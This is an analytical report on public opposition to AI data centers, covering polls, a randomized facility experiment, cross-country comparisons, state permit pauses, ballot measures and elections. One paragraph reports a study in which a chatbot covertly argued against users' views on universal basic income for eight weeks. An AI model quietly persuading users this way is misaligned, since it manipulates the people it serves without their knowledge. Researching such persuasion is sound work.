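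But the usefulness view can explain these results too. Most people bank online or stream video, and they may accept data centers for services they already value. Training a model benefits nobody until someone uses it, and a person who fears AI may think training will only make it more dangerous. The pollsters did not ask about an AI use that people value, such as medical research. If data centers for AI medical research had received as much support as those for banking, people would seem to be judging what the AI is for. If they had received as little as those for training, distrust of AI itself would be the better explanation.

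Echelon's February survey seems at first to confirm that AI reduces support. Davis writes that support among people aged 35 to 49 fell from 45% to 26% if the data center was for AI. But Echelon had asked whether knowing that a data center would train AI models would make people "more or less likely" to support it. Someone who would support it anyway is not more likely to, so the 26% does not measure support and the drop may not be real. (A data center company, Stack Infrastructure, helps fund the column.)

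Change Research's April survey is a cleaner test because it mentioned AI in only half its questionnaires, and the mention made little difference. This could be consistent with the ITIF poll if people already think of AI when they hear "data center". Reach3 found that 71% of people knew AI requires data centers, while only 49% knew this about cloud file storage and 40% about streaming movies and TV. Most people would then learn nothing new from a mention of AI, while a mention of banking would make them think of something they like better.

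### Data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a randomized experiment by University of Virginia researchers on why people oppose data centers. They asked 809 adults to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. Each person was randomly assigned only one facility, so no one was comparing data centers with the others. People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least. They opposed the data center more than the nuclear plant, as Gallup had found.

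The researchers asked respondents how much the facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. People expected data centers to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would, but to benefit the local area less than any of the other three facilities. The data center was the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. How willing people were to accept a facility depended largely on whether they thought their town would benefit.

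When people wrote down their thoughts, a third of those considering a warehouse mentioned jobs, all favorably. Only 15% of those considering a data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were skeptical. Those considering a nuclear plant wrote mainly about safety.

The researchers concluded that people use data centers to judge the AI industry. Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, quotes Maura Austin, one of the researchers, as saying, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers". But most of their results fit the local view better. They chose warehouses partly because people associate them with Amazon and so with Big Tech. Since people liked warehouses and expected jobs from them, a link to Big Tech does not seem enough to turn people against a building.

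The best evidence for distrust as a cause of opposition is that people rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead. But the distrust may result from the opposition instead. Someone who thinks a data center will take the town's water and provide few jobs has reason to think badly of the company proposing it, whatever the computers will be used for.

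Random assignment shows that people react differently to the four facilities, but not which feature causes the difference. A data center differs from a warehouse in jobs, electricity and water use, familiarity, and its connection to AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have had to describe two data centers that differed only in whether they were used for AI. With about 200 people per facility, the experiment could also detect only fairly large differences.

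The National Security Institute used another survey, of 1,991 adults in July, to profile people who want data centers, based on their demographics and the experimental conditions they had been assigned to. The profile can help a developer find supporters, but it does not show whether they support data centers because they find AI useful. In Virginia's June survey, supporters most often used the words "jobs", "community" and "future". The first two suggest local benefits, while "future" could mean the town's future or what AI might do.

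Other polls give a rough picture of who supports data centers, and the party difference is the most consistent pattern. In Annenberg's summer survey, 19% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats supported a local data center. Clark and Halsey found more support among people who favored nuclear energy. In Echelon's survey, 48% of parents and 45% of people with graduate degrees were in favor, though Clark and Halsey found no link between education and support.

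### An experiment that would settle it

Koyama and colleagues note that research on public opinion toward data centers "remains limited". The research most lacks an experiment in which researchers make AI more useful to some randomly chosen people and then ask how they feel about a data center nearby.

Researchers could recruit people who rarely or never use AI and give a random half of them free access to a good model for several months. This half would also need help using it for something that mattered to them, such as disputing a medical bill or learning a trade. The other half would get the same help later. A separate pollster would then ask both groups about a local data center without mentioning the trial, since people might otherwise answer favorably out of gratitude.

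Such a trial would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d when about 60% of people oppose a data center, each group needs about

2 × 0.60 × 0.40 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. For a five-point difference, this comes to about 1,500 per group, or 3,000 in all. But if only half the people with access found AI useful, a five-point effect of usefulness would appear as a difference of 2.5 points, and the trial would need four times as many people.

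Researchers have already randomly assigned people to different experiences of AI for weeks, on a smaller scale. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a trial that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform built for the study. For eight weeks, some people had an ordinary chatbot and others had one that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income when the subject came up naturally. The trial varied what the chatbot said rather than whether people had one, and it did not ask about data centers.

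A second experiment could test whether a data center's purpose affects how willing people are to accept it. Everyone would read about the same building, with the same jobs, water use and effect on bills, but the researchers would randomly vary its stated purpose. Depending on their group, people would read that it would help doctors find cancers earlier, run chatbots, train AI models or handle online banking. A control group would read nothing about its purpose.

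The three explanations predict different results:

| | Helping people benefit from AI | Naming a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Raises local support | Cancer detection does about as well as banking |
| Local costs and benefits | Makes little difference | All purposes do about equally well |
| Distrust of AI | Helps only if it makes people trust AI more | Every AI purpose does worse than banking |

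The results could be mixed. Support might rise for cancer detection but still fall short of support for banking, which would suggest that both usefulness and distrust matter. The researchers could also vary the effect on bills to see how large an increase would outweigh a good purpose.

The second experiment would be cheaper, but it might exaggerate the effect. In the chatbot study, one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet persuasion in everyday use, partly because only the first chatbot argued openly. But a sentence about finding cancers could also influence people far more if they read it a minute before the question than if they heard the same fact months before a council vote. The researchers should therefore ask participants again several weeks later, ideally after they have also heard from the project's opponents.

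## Whether the pattern holds outside the United States

Nobody has run such experiments, but comparing countries offers a rough substitute. If finding AI useful makes people accept data centers, countries that expect more from AI should be more willing to build them. The few published figures mostly fit this prediction. But the countries also differ in wealth, politics and how many data centers they already have, and any of these could explain the pattern.

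### What other countries expect from AI

People in poorer countries generally expect more from AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Half of those in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies, where 37% thought the opposite. People in emerging economies were also more likely to use AI regularly (80% against 58%), and the differences remained after accounting for age and education. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may offer people in emerging economies more relative to what they already have. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor.

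Rich English-speaking countries are especially pessimistic. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 25% to 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States thought AI's benefits were likely to outweigh its drawbacks. Between 31% and 36% expected the opposite, compared with 14% to 27% in the Western European countries surveyed. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) describes a similar divide in the company's latest survey of 32 countries. On average, 51% of people were excited by products and services that use AI and 50% were nervous about them, but the English-speaking countries were more anxious. Elsewhere, opinion has often improved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the countries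 Ipsos surveyed.

Ipsos and the Melbourne researchers rely mostly on online samples. In poorer countries, these tend to include too many young, educated city residents, who are the most likely to use AI. The Pew Research Center avoided this problem in its 2025 survey by phoning people or, in ten countries including India, Nigeria and Brazil, interviewing them in person. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 people in 24 countries and 5,023 Americans.

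Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, which is not quite the same as asking whether AI is useful. In the median country, 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. Americans were among the most concerned, at 50%, compared with 24% of Nigerians and 19% of Indians. But only 20% of Nigerians and 16% of Indians were more excited, not much higher than the share of Americans.

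### Public First's poll of 15 countries

Public First, which also ran the American poll for ITIF, asked people in 15 countries about AI and data centers in 2026. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* says the poll covered more than 18,000 people. The richer countries were Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the others were Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Americans and Canadians were the most likely to think AI would make society worse, on balance, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

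Support for data centers followed a similar pattern. According to TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds*, only 26% of Americans supported building more of them, the lowest figure of the 15. Support was highest in Nigeria (74%) and India (65%), and Route Fifty reports that Vietnam and Indonesia were also among the most supportive. TechInformed puts support in Britain, Germany and France at roughly a third, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests* puts it at about 30%.

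The table sets these figures beside Pew's from a year earlier. All are percentages.

| | Support more data centers | More concerned than excited about AI | More excited than concerned | Trust their own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 50 | 10 | 44 |
| Britain | 30–33 | 39 | 13 | 57 |
| France | 30–33 | 35 | 15 | 47 |
| Germany | 30–33 | 29 | 17 | 70 |
| India | 65 | 19 | 16 | 89 |
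| Nigeria | 74 | 24 | 20 | 46 |

Countries that are less worried about AI tend to support data centers more. The usefulness view predicts this, but so does the distrust view. News reports gave exact or approximate figures for only six of the 15 countries, and journalists tend to choose the highest and lowest, so the other nine could weaken the pattern. Canada would be a good test, because Canadians are about as gloomy about AI as Americans.

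The Indian and Nigerian figures may also be too high. In Pew's survey, only 46% of Indians and 61% of Nigerians had heard even a little about AI. If Public First's poll was online, as most polls of this kind are, it probably missed many of the people who hadn't. If its figures hold only for people who have heard of AI, and nobody else has an opinion, support would be about 30% among all Indian adults (0.46 × 65) and 45% among all Nigerian adults (0.61 × 74), which would put India level with Britain. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since people who have never heard of AI might still welcome a large investment, and more people have heard of AI since Pew's survey. Still, much of the gap between India and Europe could come from who answered the poll.

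Brazil shows how much the choice of sample might matter. It was among the four most optimistic countries in Public First's poll but among the five most concerned in Pew's, where 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned. The questions differed, but Pew's interviewers also reached Brazilians who rarely go online.

### How unusual Americans are

Public First's 2026 slide deck *The opposition to data centers* calls heavy opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". On support alone, this seems exaggerated, because American support is four to seven points lower than in Britain, Germany or France. If Public First divided its sample evenly, it polled about 1,200 people per country, so a four-point difference is close to what chance could produce.

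Australians may be no more supportive of new data centers than Americans. Conjointly (2026), a market research company, asked 1,088 Australians and 982 Americans the same questions in July. New data centers had the support of 27% of Australians and 25% of Americans nationally, and of 20% of Australians and 21% of Americans in their own neighborhood. Australians were also about as concerned about AI as Americans in Pew's survey (49% and 50%).

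Americans differ from Europeans much more in how many of them object. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. It found that 63% of Americans thought a data center next door would be bad news. The share in European countries was a third to a half of that, or roughly 21% to 32%. If Europeans rarely support data centers but also rarely object to them, many must have no firm opinion. Many also seem undecided about AI itself, since 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about its merits.

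Party politics may partly explain why the United States stands out, and Public First says Democrats are a large part of the reason. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, about 37% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted more data centers, compared with less than a quarter of Harris voters. Trump voters were slightly more supportive than the British, French or Germans but far less supportive than Indians or Nigerians, though it is not entirely fair to compare one party's voters with a whole country.

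### Britain

In September 2024, the British government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure, a status similar to that of energy and water systems. Most Britons do not seem to think AI is that important. In the Ipsos survey, 35% felt it had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. Only 29% were excited by products and services that use AI, down eight points from 2025, while 62% were nervous about them. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026), based on an April poll, also found the public more negative than positive, with many people undecided.

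Britons use AI less than Americans do but are not more hostile to data centers, which is hard to explain if using AI makes people accept them, as the usefulness view holds. In Mandate's survey, 37% of Britons used a chatbot weekly, compared with 47% of Americans. Yet Britons support data centers slightly more and probably object to them much less, although Social Europe does not give a separate British figure for a data center next door.

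Distrust of AI doesn't explain the difference well either. In the same survey, 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans said AI was already harming society. Britons have more confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, which might make them less eager to stop it at the planning stage. But the French trust their government to regulate AI hardly more than Americans trust theirs, and they support data centers about as much as Britons do.

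Local disputes over data centers in Britain have often been about land. In Abbots Langley, a village north of London, the district council refused a data center on protected green belt land, and the national government overruled the council in 2025. Such disputes seem less common than in the United States, and Social Europe suggests that Europeans are less hostile to AI partly because they have not yet felt many of its costs. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains British opinion. If it does, opposition should grow as developers build more, even if Britons come to find AI more useful.

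### Ireland

Ireland has had more experience of the drawbacks of data centers. Its Central Statistics Office found that they used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. The 2024 figure is about five times their share in the United States. The state grid operator, EirGrid, largely stopped offering connections to new data centers around Dublin in the early 2020s because it was worried about supply. The energy regulator has since agreed to let new ones connect if they provide their own generation or storage.

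The timing helps separate the three explanations. Irish people were arguing about data centers for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither distrust of chatbots nor disappointment with them could have started the dispute. In 2015, Apple announced a data center for its online services in Athenry, a small town in the west of Ireland. A few objectors challenged it on environmental and planning grounds, while other residents marched in support because they wanted the investment. Apple gave up in 2018 after long delays in the courts. People on both sides were apparently arguing about how the building would benefit Athenry or harm its surroundings, as we would expect if the local view is right.

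Ireland also gains more from technology companies than most countries do, because several of the largest have their European headquarters there and pay a substantial part of its corporation tax. Someone who never uses a chatbot might therefore accept more data centers to keep those companies in Ireland, while a daily user might worry about power cuts.

But planning disputes and grid rules are a poor guide to what most people think. A few objectors can delay a project that the town wants, and EirGrid was responding to engineering limits rather than public opinion. Neither Pew nor Public First included Ireland in its international survey. Ipsos did, and it places the Irish among the more anxious English-speaking publics, so distrust of AI may have added to an older dispute about electricity. The Irish case shows that data centers can become unpopular without generative AI, but not how much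 AI affects Irish opinion of them now.

### Why comparing countries can't settle the matter

The change in American opinion is the best reason for caution. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, American voters supported data centers across their country as much as Indians did in Public First's poll. Over the next thirteen months, American support fell by almost half, although Americans' general view of AI changed little. So Indians may be more supportive only because India has not yet had a backlash.

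The pattern might not have held in Nigeria for several reasons. Nigerians have lower incomes than Americans, an unreliable power grid and a pressing need for investment, so a company that promises to spend hundreds of millions of dollars may appeal to them whatever its computers do. Most have also never lived near a large data center or seen years of news stories about one. Americans have far more exposure to both, which could make them more hostile to data centers even if people in both countries found AI equally useful.

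Trust in government is another possible reason. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people mainly concerned about it. Trusting the government could make people more comfortable with both AI and data centers, even if neither opinion affected the other. This might help explain India, where 89% trust their country to regulate AI, but it doesn't explain Nigeria, where 46% do, about the same as in the United States.

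People's freedom to object matters too. In Vietnam, a one-party state that restricts protest, residents would struggle to organize the kind of campaign that has stopped projects in the United States. Without such campaigns, people elsewhere in the country hear less about the drawbacks. Some may also hesitate to criticize construction their government favors when a stranger asks.

Even if countries were alike in all these respects, a pattern between countries might not hold between the people in them. Suppose 80% of people in one country find AI useful and 70% support data centers, while in another country 30% find AI useful and 30% support data centers. Support is much higher in the country where more people find AI useful, but within each country, support could be the same among people who find AI useful and people who don't.

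Comparing people within each country would be better, and Public First asked about both AI and data centers in its international poll. In the United States, it found that people who thought AI was bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers. They were also more negative about other kinds of development, but by a much smaller margin, so general pessimism does not fully explain the result. A similar gap within Nigeria and within India would be much better evidence than their high national figures that views of AI affect support for data centers. It would not show whether those views depend on how useful people think AI is or on how much they trust it.

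## What public opinion has changed in law, elections and construction

Public opposition stops a data center only when someone with authority denies the project something it needs, such as a zoning change, a permit or a grid connection. In 2026, American voters and officials issued such denials far more often than before. But many of their restrictions are local or temporary, and companies have kept increasing their spending on construction.

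### Where opinion can act

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How the public can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning (what an owner may build on a piece of land) | City, town or county council | Hearings, council elections and sometimes a referendum |
| Air and water permits | State environmental agency | Mainly through the governor and legislature |
| Connection to the grid | Utility, grid operator and regulators | Mainly through the governor and legislature |
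| Electricity rates | State utility commission | Elections for commissioners in some states, for governor in others |
| Tax exemptions | Legislature and local governments | Elections and sometimes a referendum |
| Federal land, money and rules | President, Congress and federal agencies | National elections |

Denying a project zoning, permits or a grid connection can stop it outright, while higher rates or taxes only make it more expensive, and a company that wants the site badly enough can pay them. Neighbors have the most influence over zoning, and people elsewhere who would use the AI have no vote on it.

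### New York's permit pause

New York became the first state to pause large data centers statewide when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order on July 14, 2026. The state's environmental agency must stop issuing discretionary permits, those it can refuse, for any data center able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Foley's guide *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until another agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

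The agency can still approve any application it had declared complete before July 14, and projects that need only local permits can go ahead. Another law firm's summary, DWT's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026), therefore warns against calling the order a blanket ban. Much planned construction is still at stake. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* reports that data centers had nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connection requests pending in May, about a third of the state's record electricity demand.

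Hochul exempted data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research. This exemption comes closer than anything in the Texas or Maine measures to Nadella's idea that permission depends on useful purposes. But a data center that runs a general-purpose model would probably not qualify, even if many doctors relied on it, because people also use the model for many other things.

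State legislators wanted a tougher law. Before adjourning for the year, they passed a bill that would impose a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, add labor protections, and set separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. A 30-megawatt project can proceed under Hochul's order but would have to wait under the bill. Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to her desk on December 2, and that many upstate residents and environmental groups wanted her to sign it.

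When Hochul ordered a statewide pause in July, the industry worried that she would embolden Democrats in other states (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*), but the next governor to order one was a Republican.

### Texas stops and starts again

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had strongly supported the industry. In 2015 he signed a law that exempts large data centers from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". His tone changed in the summer of 2026, as rural communities objected to data centers and he ran for reelection. According to Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026), Abbott called in June for an end to the tax break. In August he asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a connection, and he paused approvals to power up large new ones.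 On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data centers until the reviews were done. About 300 large projects faced possible delays under the August directive, but many others fell outside it, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) did not fully stop permitting data centers after Governor Abbott ordered a pause. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The agency said it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Some construction permits had gone through an automated filing system. The agency then suspended 17 approvals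 and required developers to apply on paper.

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as voting ended. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the agency was processing permits again. ERCOT had heard from 433 of the 465 large users it had questioned but did not plan to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals was an air permit for a 750-megawatt gas plant to serve a $24 billion SpaceX data center. The pause on environmental permits had lasted about eight weeks, a short delay for projects that take two or three years to build.

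Abbott's reversal in the summer suggests that public opinion can sway even a friendly governor when an election is close. It is less clear that the reversal changed what anyone built. Hinojosa may go further, since she wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections. She can replace Abbott's directives as soon as she takes office on January 19, but most bills the legislature passes in the spring would not take effect until September 2027.

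The law she wants would ban nondisclosure agreements, require union labor, end subsidies, give communities a say over sites and make developers show that households won't pay more for power or water. None of these conditions restricts what AI can do. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN after winning. Her platform fits the view that local costs and benefits decide whether people support data centers, although a candidate who wants support from both businesses and angry voters has good reason to talk about the conditions for building rather than the technology.

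### Maine's veto

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill banning permits until November 2027 for data centers larger than 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24, and its supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority they needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

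In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Maine Governor Janet Mills calls a moratorium "appropriate" because of what large data centers have done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. Her only objection was that the bill made no exception for Jay, where the paper mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed. The $550 million data center that would replace the mill would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

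She also cited strong local support, including recent letters from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. Emails later showed that the developer had solicited letters of support to give her "cover" for the veto (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*). The town had spent two years on the project, so the writers may well have been sincere, but solicited letters are poor evidence of what most residents think.

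The veto may only have delayed a pause, since Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for one. Voters in eight towns also approved their own data center bans in November, including a permanent one in North Berwick, according to O'Connor (2026) in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*.

### How many places have acted

By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, but most of the restrictions in force were municipal, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Linklaters counts more than 300 bills related to data centers, but this total measures interest in the subject rather than opposition, since a bill offering a tax break would also count.

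Governors have tended to restrain the opposition. Hochul chose a higher threshold than her legislature did, Mills vetoed a ban and Abbott lifted his own pause. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed state rules for data centers, although one of his deputies later urged Congress to pass such rules (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*). A governor has to consider jobs and tax revenue across the whole state, which a town council can ignore when it refuses a data center.

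### From proposal to outcome in Harwood

A local dispute can end in the developer's favor, as it did in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. In September 2025 its council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a multibillion-dollar data center. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a report by a network of community groups on what worried residents. They mentioned noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of the town's character, but not AI itself.

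The dispute then turned to how the town makes such decisions. A proposed charter amendment would have required an independent review of a large project's technical claims, more public information, at least one hearing and written findings backed by evidence. These are the usual remedies for complaints about secrecy. The amendment would have applied only to later projects, not to Applied Digital. On November 3, Harwood voters rejected it by 325 to 105.

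Despite residents' earlier worries, stricter rules did not win a majority. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the amendment, has said the vote was not a simple referendum on data centers. Some voters may have welcomed the development, while others may have seen no point in adding paperwork after the main decision had been made.

Opponents of a much larger project in Prince William County, Virginia, had more success. Developers wanted to build 37 data centers, together called Digital Gateway, beside the Manassas National Battlefield Park. Elena Schlossberg, who leads a local group opposed to the project and would have lived near the buildings, did question AI's usefulness. She asks people to consider whether getting ChatGPT to pick a Netflix series is worth the damage, according to Nazaryan (2025) in *The Fight Over Data Centers*.

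But it did not win her case. In August 2025 a state judge froze the project by ruling that the county had improperly approved the rezoning, largely on the question of whether officials had followed the required procedures. A court can overturn a rezoning because the process was faulty, but not because chatbots are frivolous. Opponents who care mostly about AI therefore have to make other arguments, and the official record of a dispute may understate how much AI had to do with it.

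### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results limited development. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, lists these among 50 measures for the year: 24 bans or moratoriums, nine measures on specific projects, seven that set rules for approval or zoning, and ten nonbinding advisory questions.

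The wording of the questions cannot explain the result. A yes vote would have limited data centers in 28 of the November measures and allowed or supported them in 13. Only Harwood favored development, by rejecting a limit, so voters must have approved the other 27 limits and rejected all 13 proposals to allow or support data centers. People who tend to vote yes, or to vote no when in doubt, would not have done both.

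Still, the places that voted were not typical. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that 31 of the 38 measures known by September came from citizens' petitions, and people seldom collect signatures for a ban that their neighbors don't want. Most of the country's more than 35,000 municipalities and townships have never voted on the subject. Over half of November's measures were in Ohio, where a group called Conserve Ohio supported charter changes in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. A campaign for a statewide ban on large data centers failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed, although in an October poll reported by Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban.

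Many of the bans apply only above 25 megawatts. By the IEA's figures, that limit would spare most traditional data centers and stop the large ones built for AI. Voters who dislike AI would want a limit around that size, and so would voters who don't mind AI but worry about the power supply.

The national counts are also incomplete, since Montminy lists only four of the eight Maine towns that passed bans. McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that 46 of the 47 measures decided by mid-November limited development. Two more followed on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters approved financing for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*), so the total is now 46 of 49 measures limiting development. Hollis, Maine, votes on a moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North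 Dakota, on a ban a week later.

In both Harwood and Clarksville, the developer already had what it needed to start. Residents may have become more favorable to a project once the jobs and payments seemed real, or opponents may have thought the fight was over. Two towns are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### The November races

Several winning candidates had campaigned against the industry's terms. Besides Hinojosa in Texas, they included Keisha Lance Bottoms, the next governor of Georgia, who called for a pause on construction, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In an NBC exit poll cited by Mesa, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as major or crucial when they chose a candidate for Congress.

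That figure probably overstates the issue's importance. Voters could call any number of issues major, and the question combined AI with data centers, so someone worried only about losing a job to AI could have said yes. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that statewide campaigns rarely turn on one issue and that voters were also concerned about the cost of living, corruption and immigration enforcement. The winners she describes were Democrats in a good year for their party, which might have won many of the same races without mentioning data centers. In Texas, neither main candidate for governor was campaigning to speed up construction, so the result is weak evidence of how supporters of data centers would have voted if one had been.

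The races for Georgia's Public Service Commission are better evidence than Senate races, where the winner gets one vote in a hundred. The commission's five members decide what the state's largest electric utility can build and charge. Rising utility bills, and data centers' part in them, helped Democrats win two seats in 2025. In November 2026 they won a third and took control for the first time since 1996. Their majority can now change who pays for the power plants that data centers need.

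The industry also put millions of dollars into races from South Carolina to Arizona through Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock says the spending achieved little.

President Trump has supported construction throughout. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to ease environmental rules for data centers, offer them federal land and provide financial support. A senior official told Nazaryan that the country could not let "NIMBYism" (opposition to building near one's own home) weaken its ability to compete. Federal land can help a developer avoid a hostile council, but the order does not give Trump control of local zoning or state electricity rates, where opponents have made most of their gains.

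### How much opponents have blocked

Accounts of the backlash often say that it has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. Such totals mostly come from Data Center Watch. Its first total, which Nazaryan quotes, was $64 billion of projects "blocked or delayed amid local opposition". Only about $18 billion of that was for projects that opponents had blocked, and the rest was for delayed projects. A later report added $98 billion for the spring of 2025 alone, bringing the total well past $100 billion.

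A total like this counts a $10 billion campus that opens six months late the same as one that a company abandons. A project that stalled "amid" opposition may have stalled because its financing or power supply fell through. If a developer gives up in one county and builds the same thing in the next, the total still includes the first site. The dollar figures come from company plans, which are often larger than what the developers eventually build. But no total can include projects that companies never proposed because they expected opposition.

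Counting canceled projects avoids some of these problems. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Clark and Halsey. That is still few compared with the 465 large electricity users that ERCOT's audit covered in Texas alone. Many of those users will also never build, because developers often request more grid connections than they need.

The $64 billion equals about 8% of what five companies could spend on capital projects in 2026, and most of it was for projects that might still go ahead. Opponents have clearly changed where and when companies build. There is little sign yet that they have reduced the total built nationwide, though the state pauses and the November votes are too recent to show up in these figures.

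### What companies have offered

Companies have responded mainly to complaints about electricity bills. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and to stop asking towns for property tax cuts. In March, several of the largest technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power their data centers need.

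Opposition rose between the spring and the summer despite these promises. It might have risen further without them, or perhaps few people heard about them. People may also have doubted them, since so few trust AI companies.

A company can also raise its neighbors' bills even if it pays for every new power line it uses. If a data center adds demand faster than anyone can build power plants, the wholesale price of electricity goes up, and every customer on that grid pays more. To prevent this, the company would have to add enough new supply to meet its demand.

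Some officials want to make such promises binding. Hochul's order says everyday New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that serve large users. It gave the state's development agency 60 days to write guidance for towns negotiating with developers over infrastructure, child care or direct payments. State regulators have until February 12, 2027, to propose how to handle the costs of connecting large users. A signed agreement with a town is stronger than a pledge at the White House because the town can enforce it in court.

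### Public money

Tax breaks are the most common form of public help for data centers, and legislators of both parties now question them. A data center's servers can cost more than the building, and companies replace them every few years, so a sales tax exemption keeps saving them money. At Texas's state rate of 6.25%, the exemption saves $62.5 million on every $1 billion of equipment. Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, projects that the exemption will cost Texas nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock. Of the 31 state senators, 23 back a bill to repeal it, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee.

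Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the people closing their schools "also giving billions to data centers." Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can share that complaint, because it is about what else the money could have paid for.

Maine has gone further than Texas. On the day Mills vetoed the moratorium, she signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives. Hochul plans to seek legislation on New York's incentives in 2027. Pollsters seldom ask about subsidies, so these decisions may be the best available sign of how the politics has changed, though they reflect only what politicians think voters want.

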